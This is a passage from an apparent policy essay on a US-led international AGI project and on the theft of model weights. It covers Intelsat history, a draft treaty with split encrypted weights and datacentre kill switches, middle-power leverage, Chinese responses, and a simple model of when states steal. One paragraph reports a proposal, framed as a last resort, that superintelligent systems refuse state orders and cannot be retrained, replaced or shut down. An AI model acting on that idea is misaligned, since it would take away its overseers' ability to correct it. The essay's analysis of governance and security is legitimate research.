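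The new rules gave partners real power over Intelsat's budgets, contracts and charges, and the American company that had managed the system lost that role by 1979. The rules did not limit what the United States did outside Intelsat. The agreement exempted satellites built solely for national security, and a member that wanted its own commercial system had to consult the others, but they could only make recommendations. Intelsat also tended to spend its money where the industry was based. In 1972 the United States supplied 52 per cent of Intelsat's capital and received 92 per cent of its spending.

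The United States also kept control of the rockets. France and West Germany built two communications satellites called Symphonie, partly to improve Europe's long-run position in aerospace against the United States, according to the CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program*. The two countries had to launch them from Florida, in 1974 and 1975. Badenoch's *The unfinished Symphonie* recounts that NASA agreed only on condition that nobody used them commercially, which ended the hope of competing with Intelsat. The 40 per cent cap was already in force by then. The experience helped persuade European governments to build their own rocket, Ariane, according to a former head of the French space agency quoted in Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications*.

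A joint AI project could repeat this pattern if members voted on its budget while the American armed forces kept separate models and chips. The votes would give members no control over the power that other states feared.

The United States accepted less favorable terms in 1971 because it had promised in 1964 to renegotiate, and both sides had expected its technical lead to shrink. It had given up later influence in exchange for early control, including the choice of satellite design. This fits Ikenberry's premise that the leading state expects its power to decline. Hadshar and MacAskill acknowledge that the United States may be less willing to make such a trade over AGI if it expects its dominance to grow.

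### An Intelsat for AI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts these rules to AI in a draft treaty. The note is a work in progress, and its author expects many details to be wrong, but it goes furthest in limiting the leader. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire companies to build AGI and would ban the largest training runs outside the project.

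The United States would own 52 per cent, and the other founders would share 15 per cent. Countries that followed the rules would receive 10 per cent, and later investors could buy the remaining 23. The United States could decide ordinary votes alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or setting limits on its aims, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

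The first test may be weaker than it looks, because companies could buy shares but not vote. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, and would pass the two-thirds test by itself. The effective limit would then be the need for five other founders to agree.

The plan also includes physical protection against an American breakout. Each founder would hold one part of the encrypted weights, and using them would require two-thirds of the founders. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and every founder's leaders could disable the project's datacentres with a kill switch. If these measures worked, they would protect the other founders better than votes would. But a model has to be decrypted in some form to run, and half the chips would be in the United States, so the other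 founders would need to be sure that nobody there could copy the decrypted model.

States could also share income without sharing control. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) suggests that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. The Forethought draft would reserve 10 per cent of the equity for law-abiding countries, with half divided equally among them and half by population. If every member of the United Nations qualified, China would receive about 0.9 per cent of the equity. That could be worth a great deal if AGI transformed the world economy, but the payments would depend on the goodwill of those running the project.

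| Design | Who decides | Who holds the weights | What members receive | What discourages the leader from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Each government, at home | Companies | Chips and AI services | Its need for allied export controls |
| Allied partnership | The United States, after consultation | The project, and perhaps licensed bodies abroad | Access to models | The loss of allied money, staff and supplies |
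| Intelsat for AGI | Members by weighted vote, with an American majority | The founders, in encrypted parts | Votes, profits and chips | Split weights and kill switches |
| Income sharing alone | The leader and its companies | Companies | Money | Little except reputation |

The more tightly a plan binds the leader, the harder it is for the leader to accept. Belfield ranks an allied project above a purely private or American one for legitimacy, safety and peacefulness, but last for feasibility, even though his version gives allies no votes.

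### What middle powers can bargain with

A separate Forethought proposal advises middle powers to exploit the American need for help against China. The middle powers are democracies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea that have some influence over AI but cannot match the United States. They would continue to supply chips and chipmaking equipment and to support American foreign policy. In exchange, their companies would get the best models on the same terms as American firms, and their armed forces would get access comparable to the American military's.

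Access alone might keep these countries prosperous. The makers of a general-purpose technology often capture only a small part of its value, and much of the rest goes to the owners of factories, brands and skills that the technology makes more productive. Most of those are outside the United States. But the argument depends on several AI companies competing on price, which a single American project would end.

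If Washington refused, the middle powers would threaten to sell their chips and equipment to China instead. Forethought admits that this is far outside present politics. Belfield considers a milder threat, an allied AI project without the United States, and doubts even that, because the East Asian allies depend on American protection. Japan and Taiwan could hardly threaten to supply China, since it is the country they most want protection from. The United States and the middle powers also depend on each other's technology. ASML, the Dutch company whose machines make the most advanced chips, produces the machines' light sources in California.

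Even a credible threat of embargo might no longer work by the time partners were frightened enough to carry it out. An embargo stops new chips from arriving, but those already delivered keep working. Suppose the leader's stock of chips doubles every year. A year-long embargo would leave it with half the computing power it had expected. That is a heavy loss while progress is slow, but if automated research made each existing chip ten times as useful in that year, the leader would still end the year with ten times its present capability. It could then use that capability to build the factories it lacks at home.

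Forethought therefore suggests that the middle powers demand kill switches on American datacentres, which would let them destroy the datacentres if the United States cut off their access. Unlike the threat of an embargo, this threat would grow as the United States became more dependent on AI. The proposal shares some strengths with keeping American chips in a foreign country, but the chips could stay in the United States.

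But a government with a switch might not dare to use it, like the host of those chips. The switches would also create a risk of accidents and sabotage. If nine governments each held one, and each had an independent 1 per cent chance a year of misusing or losing control of it, the chance of at least one failure would be about 9 per cent a year. Requiring several governments to act together would reduce that risk, but the leader could then prevent the switches from being used by bribing or frightening only some of them.

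Forethought's last resort is to have superintelligent systems refuse to help any state crush the middle powers. It concedes that making this refusal truly binding would require an extraordinary transfer of power to AI, since the United States would have to be unable to retrain, replace or shut down the systems. Checking such a promise would be like predicting who would win a civil war between the government and its AI systems.

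Partners would also do better to bargain together. The European states negotiated over Intelsat as a bloc, but they had little leverage because they lacked the technology to build a rival system. Today's chip suppliers have more leverage, and could use it to obtain datacentres in their own countries.

### What partners receive today

American policy has offered partners much less than these plans would. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule that sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners could buy advanced AI chips with few restrictions, most countries faced limits on quantity, and China, Russia and others under arms embargoes could buy almost none. Poland and Portugal faced the quantity limits even though they are NATO members. American cloud companies that wanted a general licence to build abroad had to keep at least half their AI computing power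 at home.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would scrap the rule, days before companies had to start complying. Partners had no vote on either decision. The change was welcome to those in the middle group, but it also showed how quickly Washington could rewrite the terms of access.

In July 2025 Trump ordered his government to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips to models and applications. The stated aims included extending American leadership and reducing other countries' dependence on technology from America's adversaries. The largest early agreements were with individual states. The United Arab Emirates, for example, agreed to finance datacentres in the United States at least as large as those it would build at home with American chips. In November 2025 the American government approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips,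 or their equivalent, to each of two companies, one Emirati and one Saudi.

These agreements follow the "hub and spoke" pattern of the postwar American treaties in Asia. In December 2025, the United States, Japan, South Korea, Britain and others signed a joint declaration, Pax Silica, to cooperate on supply chains for chips and minerals. The declaration is not binding and gives the other signatories no say in how the United States uses AI.

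Companies have largely decided who gets access to the most capable models. In 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, led by large American firms, because of the model's hacking abilities. There were good security reasons for caution, but a foreign bank or power company had no right to the same protection as its American competitors. Forethought cites the Mythos episode as evidence that middle powers' access is already under threat. It also recalls that the American government threatened Anthropic for refusing to let the government use its models for mass surveillance. A company that promised an ally access might face similar pressure to withdraw it.

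In Ikenberry's terms, partners have so far received parts of the realist bargain, such as technology and access to markets, but very little of the liberal one. They can lobby Washington and buy American products, but they have no agreed procedure for objecting to how the United States uses its own AI.

### How the bargain looks from Beijing

Belfield argues that an allied project would frighten China less than an American one, because a president planning a surprise attack would have to hide it from allies and companies or persuade them to join. The partners would also share information about training runs and could pass some of it to China, including edited safety assessments. In the last phase of his plan, the project would become the main site for arms-control inspections. China would not be a member, because the risk of spying would be too high.

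The argument is convincing about secret training, since many governments would have to pay for the chips and would notice if they were missing. It is less convincing about the use of a finished model. Washington would make the decisions and guard the datacentres, so it might not need to tell anyone what it asked the model to do. The Forethought draft similarly lists when to deploy a model as a major decision, but not whether a member may use a deployed model in a war.

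China might also doubt that the allies would object. Six of the nine founders could approve a major decision if they had enough votes, and the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan are six of them. The first five share intelligence, and Japan has a territorial dispute with China. The other three, Germany, South Korea and the Netherlands, could not block the decision by headcount alone. Giving Japan a vote may reassure it about American power but also give China another opponent.

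Chinese officials have opposed selective arrangements of this kind for several years. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, rejects "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI, and condemns attempts to disrupt supply chains through technological monopolies. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become exclusive to a few countries and companies, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. China presents the organization as an open alternative to American blocs, though it would also extend Chinese influence.

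Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, makes the argument less combatively. She has said that rivalry between the US and Chinese governments is damaging the cooperation they need to control AI's risks, and called for scientists to keep working together. Her view is compatible with sharing safety evidence, as Belfield suggests, but it does not suggest that China would accept a subordinate place in a project designed to keep the United States ahead.

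American policy has not consistently excluded China. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, which are powerful but not its best, to approved Chinese customers if the American government received a quarter of the revenue. That gave China some access without any institution. China had little reason to rely on that access, because the same president could withdraw it.

The Forethought draft would at least let China join and buy shares and votes, and it leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make this easier. But even if China bought all 23 per cent on sale, it could not block a major decision alone. If it stayed outside, it could still receive income, access to models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. To qualify, it would have to prove that it had not trained any model above a set size without the project's permission. Like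 the Baruch Plan, this would require the rival to give up its programme first and then trust the leader's side to keep its promises.

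## Whether reassurance would reduce the theft of models

A rival that refuses a minor role in an American project can still try to copy the project's models. Reassurance might make it less likely to try, because a government that does not expect the leader to crush it needs the same technology less. This assumes governments steal mainly out of fear. Most of the recent AI cases on public record look more like attempts to make or save money, though thefts by frightened governments are the least likely to become public.

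### Why a state would want the weights

A government that feared subjugation could use stolen weights to find weaknesses in its own networks before American systems did, or to keep up with American weapons research. The weights would also be worth money. Toner (2026) points out in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that a thief gets the model's abilities without the expert team, months of research, or tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it. An army might want the model for a campaign against a neighbour, and an intelligence service might want it in order to learn what the leader can do.

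Prestige is probably a weaker motive. Bevin wanted a British bomb partly for prestige, but a stolen model brings prestige only while the theft stays secret. After American agencies accused Chinese firms in September 2026 of copying, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson credited the country's AI to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*).

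Glaser's wider theory of international politics distinguishes security-seeking states, which want to keep what they have, from greedy states, which want more for reasons other than safety. Andrew Kydd, who has modelled trust between states mathematically, argues that security seekers can reassure each other by making concessions that a greedy state would be unwilling to make. A security seeker arms, or steals models, because it feels threatened, so reassurance can change its behaviour. A greedy state has other motives and would keep stealing even if it believed the leader was harmless.

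Governments have mixed motives. China might want a stolen model to defend its coast or to blockade Taiwan, and its planners might call both defence. The thief may also be a company or a single engineer with no fear of American domination. A government that seeks security can still have firms that steal for profit, and a promise from Washington would affect those firms only if their own government then did more to stop them.

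### When theft pays

Suppose that a state tries to steal a model if *q*(*F* + *E*) is greater than *k*. Here *q* is the chance of success, *F* is the stolen model's value as protection against the leader, *E* is its value for everything else, and *k* is what the state expects to lose by trying, including through punishment. As an invented example, let *q* be 0.3 and *k* be 6.

| What the leader does | *F* | *E* | Expected gain from stealing | Does the state steal? | Chance of success below which it would stop |
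|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Nothing | 60 | 30 | 27 | Yes | 6.7% |
| Removes all fear | 0 | 30 | 9 | Yes | 20% |
| Licenses access to its models | 60 | 10 | 21 | Yes | 8.6% |
| Does both | 0 | 10 | 3 | No | 60% |

Removing all fear takes away two-thirds of the theft's value, but the state still steals because commercial and other gains justify the attempt. Licensed access reduces those gains but does little about fear, since the leader could cut it off in a crisis. The state stops stealing only when its fear is removed and it also has licensed access.

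No promise would remove all of China's fear. If the leader also licensed access, *F* would have to fall from 60 to 10 before China stopped stealing models. A promise that halved *F* to 30 would leave the expected gain from theft at 12, twice the cost.

Even if reassurance did not stop a state from attempting theft, it could lead the state to try less hard. Suppose the state can choose between the attempt above and a larger operation that costs 20 and succeeds 60 per cent of the time. When the model is worth 90 to the state, the larger operation brings an expected net gain of 34 and the smaller one 21, so the state chooses the larger. If reassurance removes the state's fear and the model is then worth only 30, the larger operation loses 2 on average while the smaller one still gains 3. The state therefore switches to the smaller attempt, and its chance of success falls from 60 to 30 per cent.

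As the last column of the table shows, reassurance also makes imperfect security more useful, even where reassurance alone achieves little. A leader that does nothing to reassure its rival has to keep a theft's chance of success below 7 per cent to prevent an attempt. Once it has removed the rival's fear, it only has to keep that chance below 20 per cent.

All of these values depend on having chips to run the stolen model. Export controls on chips reduce what the weights are worth to a thief, but they also give a rival evidence of hostility, which may increase its fear.

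### What allies have taken from each other

Allies do a good deal of spying on each other, which suggests that fear is not the main cause of spying. Pierre Marion, who ran the French foreign intelligence service in the early 1980s, later said publicly that he had set up a unit to collect the secrets of foreign companies, including American ones. He said that France and the United States were allies in politics but competitors in business and technology. France had not fully trusted Washington since Suez, but it did not need computer companies' secrets to protect itself from an American attack. In 1995 France in turn accused a group of Americans, most of them diplomats, of political and economic spying in Paris.

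Israel's motive in the Pollard case was closer to fear, but of its neighbours rather than the United States. Jonathan Pollard, an analyst for the American navy, gave Israel large numbers of secret documents in 1984 and 1985. A later CIA assessment found that his handlers asked mainly about Arab and Pakistani weapons and the Soviet arms in the region. American reassurance could not have removed Israel's fear of other countries. An AI leader would have the same difficulty with a country such as India, which might want a powerful model because it fears China or Pakistan.

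Powerful states also spy on weaker ones. In 2013 the German press reported that the United States had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone, although Germany posed no military threat to it. The most likely motive was to learn what an important government was thinking, and even a completely reassured partner would have the same motive.

These cases show that spying can continue even when a government has little fear of the one it spies on. Nobody has a reliable count of how often allies and rivals spy on each other, so we can't tell from these cases how much fear increases spying.

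### The engineer at Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of the company's AI secrets to a personal account in 2022 and 2023. Toner notes that much of the material concerned Google's own AI chips, and calls Ding the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology.

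In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The espionage counts required proof that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in August that the evidence for this was insufficient, but he let the theft verdict stand (The Standard, *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). He found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties or that Ding meant to give officials the secrets (ruling quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Atkins, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, 2026). He sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison, and the Justice Department is appealing the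 dismissal of the espionage charges.

Ding looks like a founder seeking investment. But China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that he also told investors about China's national policy of promoting AI, and applied to a Shanghai government talent programme with a plan to help China gain internationally competitive computing power. An entrepreneur would naturally present his business this way if the state was offering money.

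The programme does suggest that fear could cause theft indirectly. Governments that worry about depending on American technology pay people to develop it at home, and some of those people will steal it. If China felt safer, it might spend less on these payments, but this would take years, and Chinese companies would still want the technology.

On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three firms linked to it. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denied having invested in Zhisuan. China's commerce ministry said the country's AI achievements had "nothing to do" with stealing trade secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Sanctions on investors raise *k* for commercial theft, which a promise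 of restraint cannot do.

### Copying through a model's answers

The larger dispute of 2025 and 2026 concerned distillation, which means training one model on another's answers without taking its weights. Toner describes a report in which Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. OpenAI and Google reported similar activity. The companies' terms forbid customers from using a model's answers to train a competing one, but distillation itself is legal and common.

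On 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese firms of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) lists the three companies in Anthropic's report plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said this was "likely with Chinese government awareness". That is a much weaker claim than saying the government directed the copying, and it leaves open whether the government wanted the copying for its own security.

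Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* gives the best evidence on motives, based on a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, and company and government documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's models. A former Alibaba engineer said the method was attractive because the answer to a single expensive query could be reused. In the documents, the government encouraged distillation as a way to make AI cheap enough for factories, but did not tell companies to copy American models.

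Most of this evidence points to cost and a shortage of chips as the motives. US export controls are partly responsible for the shortage, and they make it more attractive to have an American model do the expensive computing. A promise never to attack China would not weaken this motive, but selling China more chips might. According to the same Shanghai paper, relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. A government seeking security would therefore have reason to limit the practice.

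China's commerce ministry replied that distillation was a neutral technique used around the world, including by American firms. It called the accusations evidence of technological hegemony and the pursuit of a monopoly over computing power (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The complaint about hegemony could express real fear, but it would also help defend profitable companies. Reuters reports that at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

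The two sides also disagree about how much the copying matters. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several. Toner thinks it is unlikely to be the main factor. American companies and officials have an interest in exaggerating the effect, and Chinese developers in playing it down.

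An article in Just Security argues that the government should act because copied abilities could reach the Chinese armed forces and intelligence services. That risk is a reason for Washington to worry, but it does not show that the copiers acted for military gain.

None of these cases involved stolen weights, and they probably make profit look more important than it is, because courts and customer-monitoring teams are good at catching businesses. An intelligence service that wanted a secret American military model would not seek investors or open 24,000 accounts, and if someone caught it, the victim might not make it public. The public record is good evidence that *E* is large but provides little evidence about the size of *F*.

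### Spying as a check on a promise

Some spying might make a promise of restraint easier to believe. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that their proposed standoff becomes more stable when each state can find out what the others are building, through inspection or espionage. A rival that suspects the leader of staging its restraint has more reason to believe a spy than an inspector, because a spy may see things the leader has not agreed to show.

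Better information can make an attack less likely, though it does not always do so. In the earlier example, a rival that would lose 10 by attacking and 50 by being subjugated waits if it puts the chance of subjugation at 20 per cent or less. Suppose its spies report whether the leader is preparing to use its advantage, and are right 90 per cent of the time. A rival that starts with an estimate of 30 per cent would attack without their reports. A reassuring report lowers its estimate to about 5 per cent, and it waits. If the leader is not preparing to use its advantage, the chance of attack therefore falls from 100 per cent to 10 per cent, which is the chance of a false alarm.

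But if the rival's first estimate is 15 per cent, it would have waited even without spying. A false alarm raises that estimate to about 61 per cent, so spying increases the innocent leader's risk of attack from zero to 10 per cent. Spying of this quality helps when the rival is already close to attacking but does harm when the rival is not very suspicious.

Cold War spying produced both false alarm and reassurance, if the participants' accounts are accurate. In 1981 the KGB ordered its officers abroad to look for signs that NATO was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who secretly worked for Britain, later said that his colleagues sent home alarming reports they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, has said that his reports in 1983 told the East that no attack was coming. His story makes him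 look good, but he did have access to papers that NATO would never have shared with the East.

The two superpowers had by then made some spying part of their agreements. In their 1972 arms treaties, each promised not to interfere with the satellites and other technical means the other used to check compliance. An AI leader could similarly agree not to hide its datacentres or their power supplies from satellites. This would help a rival estimate the leader's computing power without giving the rival a model.

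Hendrycks and colleagues make a related distinction in their list of hostile acts. They rank spying on a developer's messages, devices and buildings as the mildest, and stealing the weights one level higher, alongside secret sabotage. Limiting outgoing traffic would also hinder theft more than spying, because the weights of a leading model take up several terabytes, by Toner's estimate. Copying four terabytes takes about nine hours at a gigabit a second, but 37 days at ten megabits a second. A developer could therefore make copying slow and easier to notice, though a spy could still read documents and count chips.

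Spying to check American promises cannot be fully separated from spying to catch up. Stealing a model would let a rival check a promise very thoroughly, because the rival could test what the model does and whether it refuses to plan an attack. Messages that reveal American intentions may also contain research methods, some of which can be stated in a sentence. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal discussions and took details of how the company develops its technology. A rival that did the same only to check a promise would still catch up faster.

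The leader could reduce the need for spying by publishing more. Toner lists information that would be useful to share, including test results, the goals developers train into their models, and how far AI has automated its own development. She says this information overlaps little with trade secrets. She is writing about what to share with the American government and public, but a worried rival would want much of the same information. It would care most about tests of hacking and weapons skills, which she thinks developers should report directly to the American government.

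### What expected theft does to the leader

A leader that expects a rival to steal its models cannot count on a long lead. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China may therefore see no need for sabotage or war. If China can keep copying weights while AI speeds up AI development, a large gap may never open. The counterargument is that China has fewer chips and might fall behind even with identical models.

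A short lead would make restraint less of a sacrifice and more believable. Patell and Guest observe that a promise may need to last only until the rival catches up. In the earlier example, dominance was worth 25 when the leader signed and doubled every year, so a fixed penalty of 100 deterred a breach for two years. If theft ended the lead after eighteen months, dominance would have reached only about 71, and the penalty would have been large enough throughout. The leader would also give up its freedom to exploit its advantage for eighteen months rather than indefinitely. And it would expect its advantage to fade, which is the motive for binding itself that Ikenberry's argument depends on and that a growing lead removes.

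But nobody could rely on the theft happening on time. If a rival has a 30 per cent chance of copying the leader's best model in any year, it has about a 34 per cent chance of failing three years in a row. Both governments would then have an agreement designed for a short lead while the lead was still growing. Even a successful theft would close the gap only if the copied model were recent enough.

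The United States in 1945 could not stop Europe and Japan from recovering and did not want to, but an AI leader can try to stop a thief. If it expects to fail, it may try to use its advantage before losing it. It might hurry to develop a weapon, skip safety tests or keep its best models secret for longer. It would also have less to offer other states, because a licence is worth little to a state that expects to steal the model, and the leader would think it reckless to share datacentres if it expected its partners to leak.

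In 1946, news of Soviet spying in Canada helped push Congress towards secrecy rather than a quick bargain. The American response to distillation has also been mostly defensive, with public accusations and an official advisory. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the White House accused actors based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". Even so, the American and Chinese governments announced their AI dialogue only 17 days after the September accusations.

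A leader that expects theft seems more likely to become secretive than generous. One government or company can choose secrecy quickly and alone, while a binding agreement needs a rival's consent and a good deal of political support at home.

### Reassurance or better security

Security reduces *q*, the chance of success, for every thief. In the numerical example, cutting *q* from 30 to 5 per cent reduces the expected gain from 27 to 4.5, which stops the theft without any reassurance. Security also works against thieves who have no quarrel with the leader. For example, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online within about a week of Meta sharing it with researchers in February 2023.

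Punishment affects *k*, and the best-known bargain about technology theft relied on it. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. The security company FireEye later reported a steep fall in successful break-ins by Chinese groups. But the fall had begun in mid-2014, soon after the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. The United States had also threatened sanctions before the agreement, and a reorganisation of the Chinese armed forces may have contributed to the fall. By 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken the agreement. The United States had offered China no new protection from American power, so the episode does not show whether reassurance would have worked better.

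Security also has limits. A 2024 RAND study that Toner cites found that developers could make many improvements immediately, but that resisting more sophisticated attackers would require large, long-term investment. Strict controls slow research and make it harder for employees to share ideas. They also do little to prevent distillation, because a company that sells access to a model has to let customers see the model's answers.

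Better security could also make a rival more afraid. If China is relying on theft to stay close, a leader that suddenly stops the theft removes one of China's reasons for waiting. Delaney therefore suggests that people who think mutual sabotage is safer than an American race for superintelligence could forgo the highest level of security, so that rivals can see into American projects. This seems too dangerous, since the same weaknesses would let in saboteurs and criminals. Strictly protecting the weights while leaving chip numbers, power use and safety results easier to observe would keep much of the benefit.

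No study appears to have measured whether reassuring a rival reduces theft, of AI models or of anything else. Patell and Guest designed their measures to prevent war. In the survey experiments on assurances, ordinary Americans answered questions about resisting a demand. A direct test would be difficult because successful thefts often go undetected, and a country that improves its security may detect more attempts even as the real number falls. Researchers would also need a believable promise that one rival received and a similar rival did not, with no change in sanctions or security at the same time.

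The case that reassurance would prevent theft therefore rests on reasoning about motives, while security more directly lowers a thief's chances of success. A leader that wanted only to reduce theft should spend its money on security. Reassurance would matter more once a rival could no longer steal and had to choose between accepting that it was behind and trying to damage the American projects.
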